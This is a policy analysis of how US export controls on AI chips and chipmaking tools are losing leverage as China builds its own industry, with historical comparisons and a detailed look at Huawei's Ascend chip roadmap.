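# How fast US export-control leverage erodes as China builds its own chip industry

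## What export-control leverage is and how it can erode

An export control is a legal limit on selling goods or services to particular countries or companies, or for particular uses. Since 2019 the United States has used export controls to keep advanced AI chips and the machines that make them out of China, and it has negotiated parallel limits on chipmaking equipment with the Netherlands and Japan. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the American rules. It can require a licence for a whole class of goods, or it can put a company on its Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to sell to that company. Its foreign direct product rule extends these controls to goods that foreign firms make abroad with American technology, software or equipment.

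Export controls don't hurt a buyer who can get the same item elsewhere, so they target chokepoints, the steps in the supply chain that few suppliers can perform. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), a survey for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used the word for items that advanced chip production needs and that only the United States and its allies make. Leverage is the cost or delay that a country can impose by withholding such an item. It erodes as the target finds or builds substitutes.

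Chinese firms can replace American suppliers with other foreign ones or with domestic ones. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) reports that after Washington listed Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip-design company, in May 2019, Huawei began switching to other foreign suppliers, and leading US chip firms saw median revenue declines of 4 to 9 percent. A year later Washington closed off this option by extending its rules to foreign factories. Officials can also try to stop smuggling, stockpiling and the use of shell companies. A working Chinese factory is harder to counter because no American rule can take it away, though a rule can still cut off the imported parts and materials it runs on.

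### Making an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the calculations for training and running AI models. Customers buy it as a package of several pieces of silicon: logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and stacks of memory, which supply the logic dies with data.

Making a chip starts with design. Engineers decide what the chip should do, draw up its circuits and turn them into a physical layout. With billions of transistors to place, they depend on electronic design automation (EDA) software, and they license ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms. Khan and colleagues estimate that American companies had 96 percent of the EDA market in 2019, and that American and European companies together had 95 percent of the market for licensed blocks.

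A factory, or fab, then builds the circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A deposition tool lays down a thin film, which the fab coats with a light-sensitive material called photoresist. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate, and the light dissolves the photoresist along the lines of the pattern. Etching tools carve that pattern into the film underneath. The fab cleans the wafer, polishes it flat and repeats the process for the next layer. A chip may have dozens of layers. Chipmakers label each manufacturing generation, or node, with a length in nanometres, such as 7 nm or 5 nm, and a smaller number means denser chips.

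Lithography is the narrowest chokepoint in the supply chain. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. The next best machines, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), focus light through water and come from the Netherlands and Japan. For etching, deposition and inspection, fabs rely heavily on Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. TechInsights' *WFE Market Share Summary* lists these four firms and ASML as the five largest equipment makers, and shows Chinese newcomers gaining market share. Chinese firms had about 1 percent of the market for fab tools in 2019. Advanced-node fabrication is also concentrated, with Taiwan's TSMC holding a share of about 90 percent, according to the research group Epoch AI. China's leading contract manufacturer is SMIC.

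The memory beside the logic is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a vertical stack of memory dies. Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market. In packaging, the last physical step, a manufacturer mounts logic and HBM side by side on a densely wired slab of silicon so that data can move quickly between them. TSMC leads here as well. HBM and packaging get less attention than lithography, but they held back AI chip production worldwide in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's supply of HBM and of TSMC's advanced packaging that year, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies.

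Software also makes Nvidia's chips harder to replace. Most leading developers have built their models around CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, so a buyer who changes chips must also rework code. Epoch AI rates Huawei's equivalent, CANN, as far less mature, so the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips is probably wider in real use than their specifications suggest. Chinese groups are working on the problem. FlagOS, a software layer from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, now supports 35 chips from 21 manufacturers, according to the South Korean reporter 정 (2026), in *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속*.

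Khan and colleagues attributed 39 percent of the total value of the 2019 semiconductor supply chain to the United States, 53 percent to its allies and 6 percent to China. But value is a poor guide to leverage. EDA software made up only 1.5 percent of the total, yet almost nobody outside the United States sold it. Assembly, testing and packaging of ordinary chips made up nearly 10 percent, and China was already strong in that work.

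### The controls, 2019 to 2026

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) dates most of the American steps up to September 2025.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands withholds the licence ASML needs to ship EUV machines to China |
| May 2019 | The US puts Huawei on the Entity List |
| May 2020 | The US extends its rules to foreign fabs that use American tools, and Huawei loses TSMC |
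| October 2022 | The US restricts advanced AI chips (Nvidia's A100 and H100) and chipmaking equipment for all of China |
| October 2023 | The US tightens the thresholds to catch the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had made for China |
| December 2024 | The US adds HBM and more equipment, and lists 140 more companies and organisations |
| Spring 2025 | The US requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, its next chip for China |
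| Summer 2025 | The US approves H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the stronger H200, with a 25 percent cut for the US government |
| January 2026 | BIS moves H200-class chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review |
| November 2026 | BIS extends the controls to US chips that Chinese firms use through data centres abroad |

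For the first few years, Nvidia redesigned its chips each time regulators tightened the rules. When BIS restricted the A100 and H100, Nvidia cut the speed at which the chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified versions as the A800 and H800. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used the H800. BIS then changed its criteria to count a chip's total processing performance, and Nvidia responded with the H20. Memory remained available for even longer. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) pointed out in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* that Chinese firms could buy HBM in massive volumes until December 2024.

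US policy on chip exports to China loosened from the summer of 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, covers chips with total processing performance (roughly, peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received, and an independent US laboratory must test the goods before they leave. Chinese-owned companies outside China still face a presumption of denial, so a firm in Shanghai can apply for H200s on better terms than its subsidiary in Singapore can.

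Washington approved licences to sell almost 900,000 AI chips to Chinese buyers within half a year, according to a House committee's count in a Reuters story of 19 November 2026 listed by the Council on Foreign Relations. Those chips may not all have been delivered, and in 2025 Beijing had already told firms to avoid the H20.

The November 2026 rule deals with renting remote access to American chips. Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries have needed a licence for advanced chips since November 2023, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains, but a Chinese company could still log in to American chips that somebody else owned. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop firms from getting round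 existing restrictions in this way.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule's terms, which took effect on 19 November. A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, counted across linked sites. That is about 570 chips at the performance ceiling of the January policy, a small cluster by current standards. Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-headquartered users. It formally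 rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

### Three measures of erosion

People who argue about whether China is catching up are often measuring different things.

One measure of erosion is capability, meaning whether a Chinese firm can make the controlled item at all. A single working product is enough to show that it can. In 2023 Huawei put a 7 nm chip from SMIC into a smartphone, although US rules were meant to hold both companies at 10 nm. CSIS, in *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, called this a legitimate breakthrough but said it did not match the global state of the art. TSMC had pioneered a 7 nm process in 2018, and on that basis the Berlin think tank MERICS, in its overview *Semiconductors*, puts SMIC's lag at roughly five years.

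Another is volume at a tolerable cost, which depends heavily on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A fab with a 20 percent yield needs four wafers to produce as many working chips as a fab with an 80 percent yield gets from one. CSIS warned in *Balancing the Ledger* against making too much of this, since Chinese manufacturers with heavy state support can absorb losses that would bankrupt an American company. Subsidies can cover those losses, but a low yield also uses more machine time per working chip, and subsidies can't easily buy more machine time if the machines are export-controlled.

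The last is distance to the frontier, which moves. Suppose the best chip in the world scores 4 today and the score doubles every year, while the best Chinese chip scores 1. China takes three years to make a chip that scores 4. It can now produce what foreigners refused to sell it, so by the test of capability the denial has failed. But the frontier has risen to 32 in that time, so China's best chip has gone from one-quarter as good as the world's best to one-eighth, and from two years behind to three.

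Huawei can make more chips each year and still fall further behind Nvidia. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumes, very generously, that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's output would still fall from about 5 percent of Nvidia's aggregate computing power to 2 percent, because Nvidia's own output grows faster. Whether the gap appears to be growing also depends on the measure. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, but it also expects the ratio of Nvidia's performance per chip to Huawei's to grow from about 7 in 2026 to about 17.5 in 2027.

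Which measure matters depends on what the controls are meant to prevent. China needs only a modest number of sufficiently capable chips to defeat a control aimed at a weapon or code-breaking system that requires a fixed amount of computing. Relative computing power matters more when the concern is who trains the strongest AI models, and a control can then keep working long after the first Chinese substitute appears.

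### Two claims about denial, and the plans that preceded it

Supporters of the controls argue that denying China technology delays its chip industry for a long time. Khan argued in 2021 that China cannot build its own advanced chip industry without foreign equipment and materials, so it must keep importing chips, and its suppliers keep some control over how it uses them. Khan expected China to need at least a decade to develop the most advanced tools, such as EUV machines, to a standard fit for mass production.

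Critics argue that export controls help turn China into a self-sufficient competitor. Chinese customers who can no longer count on American suppliers buy from local ones, whose products improve as orders grow, while American firms lose revenue they would have spent on research. US exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, whose figures exclude sales through third countries. CSIS called the idea that the United States and its allies can significantly slow China "a hypothesis—nothing more", and said the controls might push Chinese firms into breakthroughs of their own.

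The two camps disagree less about the mechanics than they seem to. Khan listed faster Chinese development among the likely responses to controls. Partly for that reason, Khan wanted narrow controls that denied China chipmaking tools but still allowed sales of finished chips for peaceful commercial use. Since October 2022, Washington has restricted both, which gives Chinese chip designers less foreign competition at home. Denial could also delay China at first and still produce a competitor later. The camps disagree about how much of the substitution would have happened anyway.

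China intended to build its own chip industry regardless of US export controls. In 2006, the State Council's long-term plan for science and technology aimed to cut reliance on foreign technology to below 30 percent by 2020, and it made chipmaking equipment and processes one of sixteen national "megaprojects". A 2014 policy set the goal of a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, with a national investment fund, known as the Big Fund, to pay for it. Made in China 2025, the industrial strategy released in May 2015, set milestones of 40 percent self-sufficiency in chips by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. The market research firm IC Insights considered these milestones unrealistic, Evertiq reported in *Without technology, China's 'MIC 2025' to fall short of its goals*.

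An official roadmap followed that September, more than three years before Huawei's listing. The State Strategic Advisory Committee for Building China into Manufacturing Superpower's *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2015) projected that domestic output would meet 49 percent of Chinese demand in 2020 and 75 percent in 2030. It called for mass production at 16/14 nm by 2020 and for Chinese firms to supply half the equipment at successive nodes. The equipment to be developed included immersion and EUV lithography machines.

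China fell well short of its targets. CSIS puts its self-sufficiency rate at about 24 percent for 2020. *Self-Sufficient China Aims to Meet 80% of Its Own Chip Needs*, from All About Industries, gives about 33 percent for 2024 and reports a new plan by thirteen industry executives to reach 80 percent by 2030. The 2015 roadmap started from 41 percent, so these figures cannot all measure the same thing. By the start of 2021, China had produced only a small volume of chips at 14 nm.

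China set the goal of replacing foreign chipmaking tools long before anyone withheld them, but most of its early chip subsidies went to fabs that ran on those tools. *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, by Rhodium Group, found that state investment through government funds grew more than fivefold between 2015 and 2020. Khan broke down an initial $12.7 billion in chip subsidies and found that 65 percent went to fabs, 17 percent to chip designers and 8 percent to equipment and materials. In 2021, Chinese suppliers still provided less than 8 percent of the country's chipmaking equipment.

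## Earlier technology denials: Soviet computers, satellites and supercomputer chips

Three earlier American attempts to withhold technology resemble today's chip controls and have run long enough to show how they turned out: the Cold War embargo on computers for the Soviet bloc, the 1999 controls on satellites, and the 2015 refusal to sell Intel processors to Chinese supercomputer centres. The Soviet bloc took about seven years to produce its version of the leading Western computer, and it never caught up. Substitutes took about three years in the satellite case and two in the supercomputer case. Three well-known cases give only a very rough base rate, and the differences between them matter more than the average.

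### Soviet copies of IBM's System/360

From around 1950 until 1994, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to agree on which goods, including advanced computers, they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. Soviet engineers designed their own machines, and the best, the BESM-6, came close to the Western state of the art. In 1964 IBM introduced the System/360, a family of mainframes suited to mass production. Soviet planners gave up trying to outdo the West and decided to clone the System/360, according to The Digital Antiquarian's *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), a popular history. They hoped to have 35,000 of the clones, known as Ryad computers, running across the Warsaw Pact by 1980.

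According to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), a formerly secret assessment, the Soviet Union announced the Ryad project in 1967, settled on IBM's design in 1969 and started production in 1972, seven or eight years after IBM.

The Soviet Union obtained American computers and technical information despite the embargo. US computer exports to the Soviet Union rose from $2,000 in 1966 to more than $1 million in 1967, according to the chronology in Monoskop's *Computing and cybernetics in CEE*. In a University of Maryland thesis, Cappiello describes a Soviet resolution from this period that made importing foreign computers part of the official plan. The Soviets legally owned some IBM systems and could take part in SHARE, a club in which IBM's customers exchanged programs. The CIA concluded that IBM's technical information, some of it public and some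 proprietary, helped the Ryad engineers more than studying IBM machines did.

The Soviet bloc's factories struggled to build what its engineers had copied. Soviet plants tried to reproduce a series of Texas Instruments circuits exactly, but ran into production problems and had to change the design. Their circuits ran at different speeds from IBM's, which made IBM's microcode (the lowest-level software, which controls the processor directly) practically useless. One of the larger models, the ES-1050, used twelve-layer circuit boards, while American designers typically used no more than four layers. Some of these machines barely worked for long periods after installation. Western experts judged that the bloc took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them.

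In the mid-1970s the bloc was about seven years behind in general-purpose computers. The CIA expected the lag to grow, forecasting that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, which implies a lag of around fifteen years. The bloc was already falling further behind. IBM's next family, the System/370, came out in 1970–71, and the CIA doubted that any Ryad would fully match its virtual memory, which lets programs treat disk storage as main memory, before mid-1980. Ryad production died out in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had broken up and its former customers could buy Western computers freely, while IBM still makes mainframes.

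### American satellites on the munitions list

The Commerce Department licensed exports of commercial satellites until 1999, when Congress moved them to the State Department's munitions list. A speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing attributed the move to national security concerns. The rules for that list, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), also apply to any foreign product that contains an American part, so a French satellite with American components needed US government permission to fly on a Chinese rocket.

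The French manufacturer Alcatel Space began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites, built without American components, in 2002, according to CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free*. By 2008 its successor, Thales Alenia Space, was building one, Palapa-D, for the Indonesian operator Indosat so that a Chinese Long March rocket could launch it. The trade magazine Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) quotes an executive at the component supplier Com Dev as saying it had reduced its dependence on American suppliers because licences took too long.

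CSIS reports that American firms' share of the world market for satellite manufacturing fell from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05. The Space Review reports that Alcatel's share rose from around 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004. It also estimates, based on conversations with satellite executives, that American manufacturers had lost between $2.5 billion and $6 billion, mainly because of ITAR.

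The controls probably explain only part of the US loss of market share. An American industry association told Flight International that the US share of the communications satellite market had fallen from a ten-year average of 75 percent to 45 percent in 2000, two years before Alcatel began marketing ITAR-free satellites. Licensing delays may already have driven some buyers away, but the association also blamed stronger European competition. The whole market was shrinking too, from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, and Via Satellite (2000) suggested it might be impossible to say how much of the lost share was due to the controls.

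The US government took fifteen years to loosen its controls on commercial satellites. In May 2011, officials told Congress that most communications satellites could come off the munitions list without threatening national security, as Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) reported. The Departments of Defense and State's *Final Report to Congress* (2012) confirmed that two types of satellite did not belong on that list. In 2014 the government moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's list. The change helped American firms win back other customers, but Congress kept the ban on exporting the satellites to China or launching them there.

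### Intel processors for Chinese supercomputers

In 2014 the fastest supercomputer in the world was China's Tianhe-2, which ran on Intel chips. That August the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to ship its Xeon and Xeon Phi processors to certain Chinese supercomputer projects. Intel told The Register (2015) that it applied for a licence and the department refused. The following February, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) listed three supercomputing centres and the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which had built Tianhe-2, because the US government believed that their machines supported work on nuclear explosives.

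NUDT had planned to upgrade Tianhe-2 with newer Xeon Phi chips and pass 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations a second) in 2016, according to TOP500's *China Will Deploy Exascale Prototype This Year*. It designed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, which *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* (Feldman, 2017) called "plan B". Jack Dongarra, who helps compile the TOP500 supercomputer ranking, estimated that the work took about two years and judged the chip roughly equal to Intel's then-current Xeon Phi, as reported in HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator* (2017). The upgrade came in 2017, about a year late, and the machine still relied on 35,584 ordinary Intel processors alongside the new accelerators.

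A team starting from nothing would probably need more than two years. NUDT publicly presented its accelerator only five months after the listing, and The Next Platform's *China Intercepts U.S. Restrictions with Homegrown Supercomputer Chips* reasoned that the chip must already have been in development for some time.

The Intel ban had even less to do with the Sunway TaihuLight, the more famous Chinese machine of the period. TaihuLight took first place in the TOP500 in June 2016, sixteen months after the ban, with a score of 93 petaflops, nearly three times Tianhe-2's. It used 40,960 Chinese-designed SW26010 processors. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, pointed out that TaihuLight was already set to get these chips before the ban, and that its designers had used an earlier generation in a 2011 supercomputer. The ban probably made no difference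 to TaihuLight's schedule, though Feldman thought it did lead to a more concerted Chinese effort to make such processors.

In April 2021, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) widened the denial by listing the firms behind the Sunway and Phytium processors and four more supercomputing centres. That year China had two machines past one exaflop, or 1,000 petaflops, months before the first American one entered service in May 2022. *A Deep Dive On China's "LineShine" All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer* (Morgan, 2026) describes the two Chinese machines as hot, bulky and presumably expensive, because their processors were made with older manufacturing processes. China did not publicise their results, so Morgan's scores rest partly on leaks. The simulation study *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026), which used both machines, gives them theoretical peaks of 1.5 and 1.6 exaflops.

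LineShine, at the newly listed centre in Shenzhen, took first place in June 2026 with a processor that the centre designed with Huawei. It kept first place in November at 2.198 exaflops, according to *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (Xinhua, 2026). A commentary from the same state news agency, *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (Xinhua, 2026), credits much of this success to the sanctions. That explanation fits the Matrix-2000 better than Sunway, whose processors predate the sanctions. Intel wound down the Xeon Phi from 2018 for reasons unrelated to China, and American supercomputer builders turned to Nvidia and AMD.

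### Why the Soviet gap lasted

| | Soviet computers | Satellites | Supercomputer chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | About 1950 to 1994 | 1999 to 2014, and still in force for China | 2015 onwards |
| Substitute | Ryad, 1972 | ITAR-free satellites, 2002 | Matrix-2000, 2017 |
| Time to substitute | 7 to 8 years after IBM's original | 3 years | About 2 years |
| Existing alternatives | Weaker Soviet designs | Competitive European makers | Chinese processors already in development |
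| Main buyers | Soviet-bloc institutions | Commercial operators | The Chinese state |
| Gap afterwards | About 7 years, with a forecast of 15 | Small from the start | Small for the top machines |

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) argues that export controls have rarely stopped technology from spreading in the long run, and that there is little evidence that today's gap in chip performance will last. Its historical example is Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery and know-how during the Industrial Revolution. The ban failed to keep either from the United States and continental Europe, and Britain abolished it in the mid-nineteenth century. The argument takes up one paragraph of a paper that is mainly about measuring Nvidia's chips.

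Knowledge of IBM's System/360 spread quickly to the Soviet Union. The CIA found that by 1968, only a few years after IBM introduced the System/360, a Soviet ministry was investing heavily in adapting its software. The gap in working computers persisted, however, because IBM kept improving its products while the Soviet bloc was still learning to manufacture the old ones.

Chips lose their value much faster than copied spinning machines, which could earn money for many years after leaving Britain. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the performance of Nvidia's best data-centre chips at 16-bit precision, a common format for AI, has doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a country seven years behind would have chips about one-thirtieth as fast as the best. Their own measurements therefore give reason to doubt that the textile example applies to AI.

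It's hard to say how much of the Soviet computing gap CoCom caused. The CIA blamed poor supply, poor administration and a weak microelectronics industry, and some of those problems would have existed under free trade. The embargo made it harder for the Soviets to make up for them with imports. The gap lasted for decades under the embargo, but that doesn't show that an embargo alone can create one.

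China today shares some of the Soviet bloc's difficulties. It is chasing a fast-moving frontier, it understands the leading designs better than it can manufacture them, and it has to work around a foreign company's software. SMIC is roughly five years behind TSMC, not far from the bloc's seven-year lag. China's big advantage is its competitive home market. The bloc had many computer users too, but Ryad was practically its only effort in general-purpose computers, so a customer with a broken ES-1050 had few alternatives. Chinese chip firms compete for private customers, who can switch suppliers when a product disappoints. China will probably do better than the Soviet bloc did, but even if it does much better, it could remain years behind.

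The satellite case applies where another country already makes a competitive product. In 2000, European manufacturers won sixteen orders for satellites and American ones thirteen, by Flight International's count, so buyers who wanted to avoid ITAR could already buy from Europe. China has no such alternative for EUV machines. It has more options in etching and deposition, where Japanese firms compete with American ones, and American controls on those tools would be much less effective if Japan did not match them. Like ITAR, the foreign direct product rule gives foreign manufacturers a reason to stop using American technology. Doing so would be harder for them than it was for Alcatel, since the rule can cover a chip merely because American tools helped to make it.

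The supercomputer case is the most recent and involves China itself, but we can learn little from it about producing AI chips in bulk. In 2015 Washington withheld a finished processor but left Chinese firms largely free to buy foreign chipmaking tools, which it has since restricted. Supercomputers also need relatively few chips. LineShine has 13,789,440 cores at 304 per processor, or 45,360 processors, about 6 percent of the Council on Foreign Relations' generous figure for Huawei's AI chip output in 2025. A nuclear weapons laboratory can do a great deal with one such machine, and a government that wants one can accept high costs and power use. Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC'26*, lists the LineShine processor at 690 watts, with two of every forty cores switched off, and Morgan thinks the spare cores are there to raise the yield. Chinese AI companies, however, need hundreds of thousands of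 chips, at a price that lets them compete with rivals who buy from Nvidia.

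## Huawei's Ascend AI chips

Huawei ships about half of the AI accelerators that Chinese companies make, so its Ascend chips are the best test of whether China can replace Nvidia. They have already taken over much of the Chinese market. But the best Ascend of 2026 is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, and Huawei can't make enough chips even for its Chinese customers.

### Losing TSMC

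Huawei was keeping up with Nvidia when the United States cut it off. It announced the Ascend line in 2018 and released the line's first large chip, the Ascend 910, in 2019. TSMC made the logic dies on a 7 nm-class process that used EUV machines, according to Lockwood's *Ascend 910*, a reference page on the series. On paper the 910 could do 256 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, about twice as many as Nvidia's V100, the chip it competed with. When Washington extended its rules to foreign fabs in 2020, TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders, and Huawei had to turn to SMIC, which had no EUV machines.

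Its next chip, the 910B, reached customers in 2023. A Huawei executive said the following year that it ran at 80 percent of the speed of Nvidia's A100 in some tests of training language models and beat the A100 by 20 percent in others, according to Silicon UK's *Huawei Claims AI Chip Equals Nvidia*. Even if Huawei's tests are accurate, the 910B only matched a chip from 2020, and Nvidia was by then selling the H100, which is about three times as fast as the A100.

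Chinese buyers could not legally buy the H100, though. They were choosing between Huawei's chips and the weakened chips Nvidia made for China, and by early 2024 they no longer thought Nvidia's were significantly better, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gordon (2024). The controls had lowered the standard Huawei had to meet to win customers.

Huawei's 910C combines two 910B chips in one package. It went into mass production in early 2025, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025).

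Many of Huawei's supposedly domestic Ascend chips contained dies made by TSMC. In October 2024, TechInsights took apart a 910B and found a TSMC logic die. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die, and Washington put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. CSIS estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million dies through intermediaries. Each 910C uses two dies, so that would be enough for about a million chips, before losses in packaging.

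Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the 910C also found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix. Lockwood lists SMIC as the manufacturer of the 910C's dies. TSMC and SMIC probably each made some of the dies, but nobody outside Huawei knows the proportions. Ascend sales up to 2025 therefore show that Huawei could design a useful chip and get around the controls to have it made, but they are poor evidence of what Chinese fabs can do.

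### The 950 series and the roadmap

Huawei had long been secretive about its chip business, but it published a three-year plan for new Ascend chips in September 2025, a day after Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips (Semafor, *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements*, 2025). The plan scheduled two versions of the Ascend 950 for 2026, the 960 for the end of 2027 and the 970 for the end of 2028.

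The table compares each Ascend generation with an Nvidia chip from the same period. Speeds are theoretical peaks in petaflops. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits, so a 4-bit speed can't be compared with a 16-bit speed from an earlier row. The Ascend figures come mostly from Lockwood and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. The 910B figures are the 910C figures halved.

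| Ascend chip | Date | Maker of the logic | Speed | Memory | Nvidia chip | Speed | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910 | 2019 | TSMC | 0.26 (16-bit) | 32 GB, 1.2 TB/s | V100 | 0.125 | 32 GB, 0.9 TB/s |
| 910B | 2023 | SMIC and TSMC | about 0.4 (16-bit) | 64 GB, 1.6 TB/s | H100 | 0.99 | 80 GB, 3.35 TB/s |
| 910C | Early 2025 | SMIC and TSMC | 0.8 (16-bit) | 128 GB, 3.2 TB/s | B200 | about 2.25 | about 180 GB, 8 TB/s |
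| 950PR | Early 2026 | Mainly SMIC | 2 (4-bit) | 128 GB, 1.6 TB/s | B300 | 13.5 | 288 GB, 8 TB/s |
| 950DT | Late 2026 | Mainly SMIC | 2 (4-bit) | 144 GB, 4 TB/s | B300 | 13.5 | 288 GB, 8 TB/s |
| 960DT | Early 2027 (planned) | SMIC | 4 (4-bit) | 288 GB, 9.6 TB/s (reported) | 2027 flagship | about 70 | – |

The last Nvidia speed is derived from Epoch AI's forecast of a 17.5-fold gap. Nvidia also has a newer chip than the B300 in 2026, Rubin, so the 950 rows slightly understate Nvidia's lead.

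At 16-bit precision, the 950 is slower than the 910C, the chip it replaces. Lockwood lists the best version of the 950DT at 0.55 petaflops, against about 0.8 for the 910C. The 950 has much less silicon. Epoch AI puts the 910C's two logic dies at about 665 square millimetres each and the 950's at about 400, and thinks Huawei shrank them because it now depends much more on SMIC. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, and the resulting losses rise quickly on an immature process.

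Huawei made up for the smaller dies by adding support for 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, which AI developers now prefer to other formats of the same size and which the 910C's arithmetic units could not use. This helps developers who can work at low precision, but Nvidia took the same step earlier. At 8-bit precision the 950DT reaches about 1 petaflop, half the H100's speed, with similar memory bandwidth. Epoch AI concludes from this that Huawei is about four years behind.

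The two versions of the 950 use the same logic die but different memory. During prefill, the first stage of answering a prompt, a language model processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decode, the second stage, it generates the answer piece by piece, fetching its parameters from memory for each piece. The 950PR is for prefill and has only half the 910C's memory bandwidth. Huawei saves its scarce fast memory for the 950DT, which handles decode and training.

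Huawei released the 950PR on schedule, but the chip did not quite meet its planned specifications. The first card with the chip, the Atlas 350, went on sale on 20 March 2026. It uses a version with 28 of the die's 36 cores switched on, so it reaches 1.56 petaflops at 4-bit precision instead of 2, and it has 112 GB of memory instead of 128. Chipmakers, including Nvidia, routinely switch off some cores so they can sell dies with defects.

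Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's when price is taken into account. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, Nvidia's chip gives 3.4 times as many 4-bit calculations per dollar, but the two are level on memory bandwidth per dollar, which often matters more for decode. Huawei has since told customers that the 950DT will cost 60 percent more because components are scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If the increase applies to a price near $20,000, the 950DT would offer less memory bandwidth per dollar than the B300.

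In September 2026 Huawei moved up the schedule for its next generation of Ascend chips. It now expects the 960DT, the version for training and decode, to be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and the 960PR in the third quarter. But it does not plan to sell a complete air-cooled system based on the 960 until the third quarter of 2027, or a liquid-cooled one until the fourth, according to *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布！新款AI芯片将提前9个月推出* (董, 2026). Customers who want a large cluster may therefore get it only slightly sooner than under the old plan.

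The 960DT's memory is less certain than its speed. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives 288 GB, citing The Register, but Lockwood could not find where the figure came from. It is plausible because Huawei planned in 2025 to double the 950's memory, which is 144 GB.

ServerNews also reports targets of 3.6 petaflops at 8-bit precision and 14 at 4-bit for the Ascend 970 in 2028, and twice those speeds for the 980 in 2029. In 2025, Huawei's targets for the 970 were 4 and 8 petaflops, so it has given up a little 8-bit speed for much more 4-bit speed. That probably helps people who run models more than people who train them.

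Huawei wants the Ascend 970 to have four times the performance of the 950, but very little of that improvement can come from better manufacturing. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase transistor density by only about 20 percent. Huawei will have to use larger dies or put more of them in each package, and both increase failures and costs. Later, it hopes to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding, and the first Ascend to do so is due in 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack logic in 2028, on a much denser process.

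### Linking weaker chips into larger systems

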